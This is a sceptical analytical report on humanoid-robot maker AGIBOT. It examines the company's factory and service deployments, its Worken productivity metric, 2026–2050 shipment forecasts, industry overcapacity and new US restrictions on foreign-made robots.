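The telecoms company China Mobile is among AGIBOT's larger service customers. In 2025, Qiao named it as one of several companies whose orders were each worth between tens of millions and more than 100 million yuan, but he did not say how many robots it ordered. AGIBOT's robots greet customers in business halls and show them around, among other jobs.

Most of the other evidence comes from the company itself. After its April 2026 partner conference, AGIBOT published *How AGIBOT’s Seven Solutions Are Reframing the Commercialization of Embodied AI*, which lists customers and results. AGIBOT says its robots increased the number of people entering shops run by Anta, a sportswear chain, by 20%. It also says robots in the Guangzhou Metro answered up to 80% of passengers' questions and cut operating costs by 13%, and that Haidilao, a restaurant chain, uses them to greet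 people and manage queues.

AGIBOT didn't publish the number of robots, the test period or a comparison group for any of these results. A humanoid in a shop doorway attracts people partly because few have seen one, so the 20% may shrink as robots become common. "Up to 80%" is a maximum, and passengers mostly ask a few simple questions that a touchscreen could answer. The metro's 13% saving would be the most interesting result if AGIBOT explained which costs it covers and whether they include the cost of the robot.

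The list also includes different kinds of robots, and two of the uses are not evidence that customers want humanoids. At Shanghai Hongqiao airport, where AGIBOT reports an 18% saving, the robots clean floors. The power company State Grid uses robots to patrol rough ground, a job for which AGIBOT offers four-legged models.

### Factories

Fulin Precision, a car-parts maker in Sichuan, was the first factory to place a large order. *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant, Could Potentially Replace Two Human* (Qiao, 2025) reports that the plant had four A2-W robots in July 2025 and that they moved more than 800 boxes in three hours. Early results suggested that one robot could do the work of up to two people. In August 2025, Fulin ordered nearly 100 robots for tens of millions of yuan.

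It is doubtful that all 100 robots at Fulin were working by spring 2026. AGIBOT wrote in its customer list that its robots there move "hundreds" of containers per shift. At the July 2025 pace, the original four would move more than 2,000 in eight hours, and 100 would move more than 50,000. The figure fits a small team much better than a fleet of 100, unless AGIBOT meant hundreds per robot or the factory has fewer containers to move than the robots could handle.

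Joyson, another car-parts supplier, tried the G2 in a safety-equipment plant at the end of 2025. Gasgoo reported a success rate of about 99% and an average cycle of 15.28 seconds, 15% shorter than the line's previous 18 seconds. At about 236 attempts an hour, that means a failure roughly every 25 minutes. Gasgoo described the project as a test of a single workstation. In August 2026, Counterpoint referred to groups of G2s at Joyson, so the company may have expanded the project since.

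At SAIC-GM, a carmaker, AGIBOT's robots handle battery cells. AGIBOT described the work as "near-continuous" but did not give the number of robots, hours or failures. It did give figures for two chip makers, up to a million chips a day at HT-Tech and 100,000 at Intel. Robots that load test machines usually move chips in trays, so if a tray held 100 chips, moving a million would take only 10,000 trips.

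AGIBOT's list may not be fully reliable, because it describes the work at Longcheer as continuous 24-hour operation, which the livestream there didn't show.

The newest factory customers are at an earlier stage. JCET, which packages and tests chips, has a first batch of G2s loading trays at its plant in Lin-gang. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) called this a successful trial run and reported a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. At just under 25 seconds per cycle, one robot would need about four weeks of nonstop work to make 100,000 attempts. It would need about 12 weeks without a single failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence. Several robots could do it sooner, but Gasgoo doesn't give the number of robots or the length of the trial.

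Lens Technology's project is still only a plan, and Lens also earns money from AGIBOT's group by building PrimeBot's small robots.

| Customer | Robots reported | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimelong | more than 350 | regular work since September 2026 |
| Fulin Precision | 4 installed, nearly 100 ordered | regular work, at an unclear scale |
| SAIC-GM | not given | in use, according to AGIBOT |
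| Joyson | not given | workstation test in late 2025, probably expanded |
| JCET | a first batch | trial run in November 2026 |
| Lens Technology | dozens | signed plan in November 2026 |

These sites can't account for most of AGIBOT's industrial robots. The company had built more than 2,900 of the wheeled G series by March 2026. Some may have gone to factories that don't publicise their robots, but many probably went to data collection, since AGIBOT's own researchers used G models for most of their recordings and experiments. The number of G robots built is therefore a poor guide to the number in factories.

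### The forecast of 1,000 deliveries

In June, AGIBOT forecast more than 1,000 industrial and commercial deliveries by the end of 2026. Whether it is on course depends on what counts as a commercial service. If a theme park does, Chimelong alone had taken more than a third of that number by October, and its planned expansion to 1,000 robots would almost meet the forecast without any deliveries to factories.

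Public reports account for only a few hundred AGIBOT robots in industry at most, even with a generous guess for JCET, whose batch size is unknown. AGIBOT delivered one G2 to Longcheer in June, and Lens plans to use dozens of robots. Neither AGIBOT nor Longcheer has announced that the tablet factory reached its planned 100 robots.

Counterpoint's estimates suggest that the real number could be higher. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 robots from all makers in the first half of the year. If AGIBOT supplied 43% of those, the same as its share of the whole market, it shipped about 1,700. That is probably too many, because so much of its output is X robots for shows and teaching. But even half that share would be about 850 robots in six months, a pace that would take AGIBOT past 1,000 industrial deliveries for the full year. The forecast may well come true, but the named customers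 are not enough to show it.

### Worken

Worken, the measure of robots' work that AGIBOT introduced on 29 October 2026, takes its name from "work" and "token", the unit in which AI companies measure and sell the output of language models, as Koetsier (2026) explained in *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*. AGIBOT (2026) called it "a proposed framework". Yicai gives the formula:

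Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output ratio

A robot is active if it is on the job and not in a warehouse. Autonomous hours are the hours it works without depending on people. The output ratio compares what the robot produces with a benchmark, such as what an average person would produce in the same time. One Worken is therefore roughly one hour of a person's work.

A hypothetical factory has bought 100 robots. Sixty are on the line and the rest are in storage or under repair. Each of the 60 runs for ten hours a day, eight of them autonomously and two with a person's help. The robots work at 80% of a person's speed.

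60 × 8 × 0.8 = 384 Worken a day

That equals the work of 48 people on eight-hour shifts. A buyer who knew only that the factory had 100 robots running ten hours a day might have expected the work of 125 people.

The formula doesn't subtract the time of the people who look after the robots. If the factory needed one employee for every three active robots, 20 people would spend 160 hours a day on them, and the net gain would fall from 384 hours to 224.

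AGIBOT has published one result, for its 300 robots at Chimelong. They had produced 33,480 Worken, the highest total of the sites it had measured, Yicai reported. The article doesn't say what period this covers. It must be more than a day, because otherwise each robot would have done more than 111 hours of human work in a day. If it covers the 36 days from the park's opening to the announcement, each robot averaged 3.1 Worken a day, or about three hours of a person's work.

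That is not much for a robot on duty from nine to five, and it is close to the time employees spend supervising it. With one employee for every three robots, an eight-hour shift comes to about 2.7 hours of supervision per robot per day. On these assumptions, the robots barely save any labour. The calculation would change if the 33,480 figure covers a shorter period, or if the employees also do other work. Chimelong may not mind either way, since people visit the park to see the robots and employees could not replace them as an attraction.

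The park also shows why the output ratio will be hard to agree on. A factory can count tablets per hour, but it is much less obvious how to compare a dancing robot with a dancer, or a robot that loses games on purpose with a person. In *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, O'Shei (2026) expects this benchmark to be the contentious part, because people adapt to unexpected packaging or badly placed boxes, while a robot's ratio depends on how narrowly the task is defined. He also warns that counting the hours a robot is switched on can hide frequent help from operators, resets and pauses to cool down.

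AGIBOT calculates Worken internally, with no outside auditor. It chooses the benchmark, counts the hours and decides what qualifies as help. It is also applying to register the name as a trademark, which could stop competitors from using it. Wang told Yicai that customers might one day buy work by the Worken instead of buying robots, but that this was only an idea so far. Customers who paid that way would have a strong reason to check the hours.

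Gasgoo lists Shangri-La hotels and Kuanzhai Alleys, a historic district in Chengdu, among the other pilot sites. A single Worken total for each site would be of little use, since 300 robots working one hour produce as many Worken as 100 robots working three. The separate parts of the formula would be far more useful, along with the number of robots delivered to each site and the hours staff spent helping them. A buyer could then tell whether most of a site's robots were idle or all of them worked but needed constant help.

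## Forecasts of demand and how they have fared

Forecasts from early 2026 greatly underestimated how many humanoid robots would ship that year. But most of the additional robots did not go to factories, and the forecasts for 2030 and beyond depend on factories and other workplaces buying humanoids.

### The forecasts for 2026

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for China twice, from 14,000 humanoid robots to 28,000 and then, on 23 June, to 50,000. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* dates the 14,000 forecast to January, but CFi reports that the bank had already raised it to 28,000 at the start of the year. In April, TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would almost double.

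Two research firms published forecasts in August, after making their estimates for the first half of the year. Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 shipments worldwide, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, and Smart Analytics Global expected about 60,000, according to GDN Online.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for 2026 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
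| Morgan Stanley | by January | 14,000 | China, sales to outside customers |
| Morgan Stanley | early 2026 | 28,000 | the same |
| TrendForce | 9 April | growth of 94% | Chinese output |
| Morgan Stanley | 23 June | 50,000 | China, sales to outside customers |
| Smart Analytics Global | August | about 60,000 | world |
| Counterpoint | August | more than 50,000 | world |

Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese makers shipped about 18,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than Morgan Stanley first forecast for the whole year. Another 9,500 by December would take them past the bank's second forecast, and AGIBOT alone was building robots at a faster rate than that in the summer. The comparison is slightly unfair to Morgan Stanley, whose forecasts leave out prototypes, trial robots and robots that makers keep for themselves.

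TrendForce's forecast of 94% growth was also too low. AGIBOT and Unitree had each built about 11,000 robots by 12 August, a pace of roughly 36,000 between them for the year. If they had nearly 80% of shipments, as TrendForce expected, the Chinese total would be about 45,000. That would be 94% growth only if China had made 23,000 humanoids in 2025, more than any research firm counted worldwide. TrendForce's forecast of market share was more accurate, since the two companies accounted for about 77% of Chinese shipments in the first half.

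Timing explains much of the error. AGIBOT's output almost quadrupled around the turn of the year, too late to appear in analysts' January figures. The count for 2025 was also too low, which would make forecasts based on it too low even if their growth rates were right. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 28,000 represented growth of 133%, so the bank was starting from about 12,000 Chinese robots. Omdia first counted 13,000 worldwide, including 4,200 from Unitree. By July it was counting around 15,000, with more than 5,000 from Unitree, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

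Small robots also pushed up the total. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley expects half-size models to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026, mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer service. The bank nevertheless attributed its June increase partly to a shift from demonstrations to commercial work. Among other orders, it cited State Grid's plan to spend 6.8 billion yuan on 8,500 robots, only 500 of them humanoids.

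For Counterpoint's August forecast to be right, makers would have to ship about 28,000 robots in the second half of 2026, 27% more than in the first. Smart Analytics Global's August forecast of 60,000 for the year would require nearly 41,000, or 2.1 times its first-half count. The firm recorded a similar proportional rise in 2025, from 5,100 shipments in the first half to 11,300 in the second. But AGIBOT's output was nearly flat in the summer of 2026. If it ships about 10,500 robots in the second half, the other makers together would have to ship almost three times as many as they did in the first half for the total to reach 60,000.

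Which forecast looks right could depend on what counts as a humanoid. The figure of 60,000 would be much easier to reach if the count included the small consumer robots from PrimeBot, AGIBOT's sister business.

### Forecasts for 2030 and later

Forecasters agree closely about 2030 and hardly at all about 2050.

| Year | Forecaster | Robots a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | Morgan Stanley | 446,000, China only |
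| 2030 | Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 |
| 2030 | IDC | more than 510,000 |
| 2035 | Omdia | 2.6 million |
| 2050 | Deutsche Bank | 7 million |
| 2050 | UBS | 86 million |

All three figures for 2030 depend on shipments roughly doubling every year from 2025. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of nearly 95%. Five years of growth at that rate would raise shipments from its 2025 total of 18,000 to about 508,000, while growth of 60% a year would raise them to only 189,000. The fast start in 2026 makes IDC's figure easier to reach, since shipments of 50,000 robots that year would then need to grow by just under 80% a year.

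IDC assumes that hardware and AI will improve, that robots will become more useful, and that leasing will make them easier to afford. It expects wheeled humanoids, the type AGIBOT sells to factories, to grow fastest, at about 120% a year. Morgan Stanley assumes that full-size robots will rise to half of shipments in 2027 and 70% in 2028 as they get better at handling objects. The average price would then rise slightly, after falling 15% in 2026. Last winter, however, AGIBOT's output shifted toward half-size robots, which made up almost two-thirds of those it built.

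The Swiss bank UBS estimates demand of 86 million robots in 2050 and a market worth US$1.4 trillion to US$1.7 trillion, Zhang reported. That implies US$16,000 to US$20,000 per robot, well below AGIBOT's current revenue of about US$30,000 per robot. RBC Capital Markets has a much larger figure, US$9 trillion, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. But that is the total addressable market, or what customers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a sales forecast. Deutsche Bank forecasts 7 million robots, about one-twelfth of UBS's estimate. The range is too wide for any of these figures to be much use in judging a three-year-old company.

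### Why UBS expects no electric-car moment before 2030

UBS analyst Phyllis Wang used "electric vehicle moment" to mean a jump in annual sales from millions of robots to tens of millions within a short period. She thinks this is unlikely before 2030. The table's three forecasts for 2030 are consistent with her view, as all are below one million.

She gave immature AI as one reason. Someone who buys an electric car already knows how to drive it, but engineers still have to train a G2 for each new job. Yao Maoqing of AGIBOT has told Zhang that the goal is to make buying a robot like buying a car that you can use right away.

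Phyllis Wang's second reason is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, whereas someone has to record most examples of robot work. Dingjiao One estimated that there is tens of thousands to millions of times more data for language models than for robots. The third reason is regulation. A robot that works among people can hurt them, and without settled safety rules a buyer can't easily tell how to use one lawfully.

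The market analyst Marco Wang is more pessimistic. He expects no commercial turning point until after 2032 and forecasts just over 700,000 shipments for real-world applications by 2035. That is about a quarter of the total Omdia forecast, as reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), though Omdia may be including robots for shows and research, which would explain part of the difference. Wang also doubts that the hardware lasts long enough, a problem that better AI would not solve.

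### The case that there are too many robots

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 makers and needed to stop very similar products from flooding the market and crowding out research.

Global Times reported a later government count of more than 140 makers and over 330 models in 2025. Most of these companies sell very little. By Counterpoint's count, the five leading makers took 86% of shipments in the first half of 2026, leaving about 3,100 robots for everyone else. That averages about 23 each for the 135 or so other Chinese makers, and fewer if foreign makers' robots are subtracted.

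Investment has outpaced sales. By the end of 2025, investors had put 73.5 billion yuan into Chinese embodied AI and robotics, more than five times what Morgan Stanley expects the country's humanoid market to be worth in 2026. The investment figure includes other robots, so the ratio for humanoids alone is lower. The Chinese government, which warned of a bubble, has also encouraged new makers by telling local governments to give start-ups land and offices, and banks to lend to them on easy terms. That support can keep a company in business without customers, so the number of makers is a poor measure of demand.

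The largest makers are planning capacity for far more robots than forecast demand in the near term. Unitree has committed to a capacity of 75,000 humanoids a year, according to TrendForce, and AGIBOT claims more than 100,000. Their combined capacity would be over three times Counterpoint's global forecast for 2026. Rental prices had already fallen sharply by the end of 2025 as output grew.

In April 2026, some investors who shared these doubts told Dingjiao One that they valued robot companies at a discount to AI companies because humanoids still had no clear source of demand. One thought even that discounted value could fall to zero if the industry found no real uses that year. Investors as a group have since become much more willing to pay, as AGIBOT's rising valuation shows, but they may be counting on a stock market listing as much as on demand for robots.

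A more direct reason for doubt is that the robots work slowly. According to Xinzhiyuan, Morgan Stanley found that leading makers' humanoids were about 30% as efficient as a person in factories. In April, Longcheer's Li Long said it took two G2s to match one person, which is about 50%. By June, on a rough comparison, the eight robots on the tablet line were doing the work of six or seven people. The G2 has therefore done better than 30% in one carefully prepared job, but a factory with a less suitable job has little reason to expect the same.

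### Whether volume solves the problem

AGIBOT argues that makers have to build many robots before demand is certain. Deng Taihua said at the company's April conference that without scale, a maker gains no cost advantage and accumulates no data. He did not dispute that existing demand is limited. He said the market for research robots is already close to its ceiling, and growth until 2030 has to come from robots that do useful work.

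The argument about cost has some support. Unitree earned a gross margin of 60% on its humanoids and four-legged robots in 2025, according to TrendForce. Making them cost about 40% of what they sold for, so Unitree can cut prices a long way before it loses money on each sale. But it also makes most of its own motors and gearboxes, and the margin doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from volume. AGIBOT has reduced waste at one important supplier, but its revenue per robot has not fallen and its margin is unknown. There is no public evidence yet that higher output has made AGIBOT's robots cheaper for customers.

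The argument about data holds for some robots. In the experiment with G2s packing phones, the success rate was much higher with 96 robots than with four, but all were practising the same task. An X2 dancing at a wedding collects no data on how to fit a tablet into a test machine. Even a G2 on a production line repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times a shift, so its recordings are less varied than their length suggests.

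AGIBOT would get the most useful data from many G2s doing different jobs at customers' sites, if the customers let it use the recordings. But it first has to make the robots good enough for customers to buy. Making more robots can't solve that problem by itself, although AGIBOT can subsidise early projects, lease robots or collect the data itself.

### Trade restrictions

Foreign customers could absorb some of the extra supply. AGIBOT has not published sales by country, but Zhang reported that the overseas share of its revenue rose from less than 10% in 2025 to nearly 20% in the first half of 2026. On total revenue of almost 2 billion yuan, overseas revenue would be close to 400 million yuan. The company's main target markets are North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea.

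On 28 July 2026 the United States closed its market to most new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them there. It added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", a category that includes humanoids and quadrupeds, to its Covered List of equipment that it may not approve. National security agencies had concluded that such robots could collect data on Americans or be hijacked remotely.

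Sellers can still import models that already have approval, according to the FCC's fact sheet (FCC, 2026), although some headlines called the rule an import ban. Unitree told investors that its existing main products remained authorised but that future models might not be (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The rule will therefore have more effect as current models age. AGIBOT replaces its models quickly, having launched the A3 in February and the A3 Ultra in July.

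The restriction depends on where a robot is made, not on who makes it, according to the formal notice (FCC, 2026). American companies that build robots abroad face it too, and a Chinese company could in principle avoid it by manufacturing in the United States. The Department of War can also exempt a device it considers safe. The FCC has since granted Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

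The FCC's rule doesn't apply to purchases by the federal government. Two bills in Congress would restrict those purchases, and a third deals with commercial sales:

- The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or operating certain unmanned ground vehicles. LegiPlex's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) records that the Senate bill was introduced on 26 March, and it had gone no further by June. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a House version on 2 April, which went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.
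- Section 163 of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or using humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran, as Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reported. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.
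- The GUARD Act would have security agencies review Chinese humanoids and robot dogs for the Covered List. The FCC's July decision has already gone further, by covering robots from every foreign country. The bill's sponsor, John Moolenaar, argued that state subsidies let Chinese makers sell at artificially low prices and could bankrupt American rivals, Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reported.

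These measures can hardly change the totals for 2026, because Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers sold only about 15% of their humanoids outside China in the first half of the year. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the FCC's decision removes an important future market but will not materially slow China's humanoid industry. The decision matters more for the long-term forecasts. IDC and UBS published theirs before it, and RBC expects up to 40% of the eventual market to be outside China. If Europe or Japan followed the United States, Chinese makers would depend much more on their home market, which already has too many makers.

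### What the forecasts are worth

Several forecasters earn money from the industry they forecast. IDC's article ends by offering its advisory services to companies planning to enter the market. In the same report as its 50,000 forecast, Morgan Stanley raised its 12-month price target for Leaderdrive, which makes gearboxes for humanoids, from 269 to 464 yuan. A month later, one of Chan's sources named the bank among those working on AGIBOT's Hong Kong listing. Banks have rules to separate their analysts from the staff who sell shares, and there is no evidence that this work influenced the forecast. Morgan Stanley's earlier errors were also underestimates. But a bank that hopes to sell shares in robot makers benefits when investors expect rapid growth.

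The forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. Deutsche Bank doubled its 2026 forecast to 50,000 robots one week before Morgan Stanley arrived at the same figure, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. Morgan Stanley gave suppliers' expansion as one of its reasons. One supplier, Xinje Electric, plans enough capacity in 2026 for about two million motors of a type used in humanoid joints, which would supply 80,000 robots at 25 motors each. Suppliers expand partly because they expect demand to grow, so their plans are weak evidence that it will.

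Forecasts of how customers will use robots are a better test of AGIBOT's claim that robots are moving into real work than forecasts of shipments. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. Counterpoint put the share for manufacturing and logistics at only 18% in the first half of 2026. IDC expects shipments to manufacturers to more than triple in 2026, but total shipments are on course to roughly triple too, so the factories' share would stay about the same.
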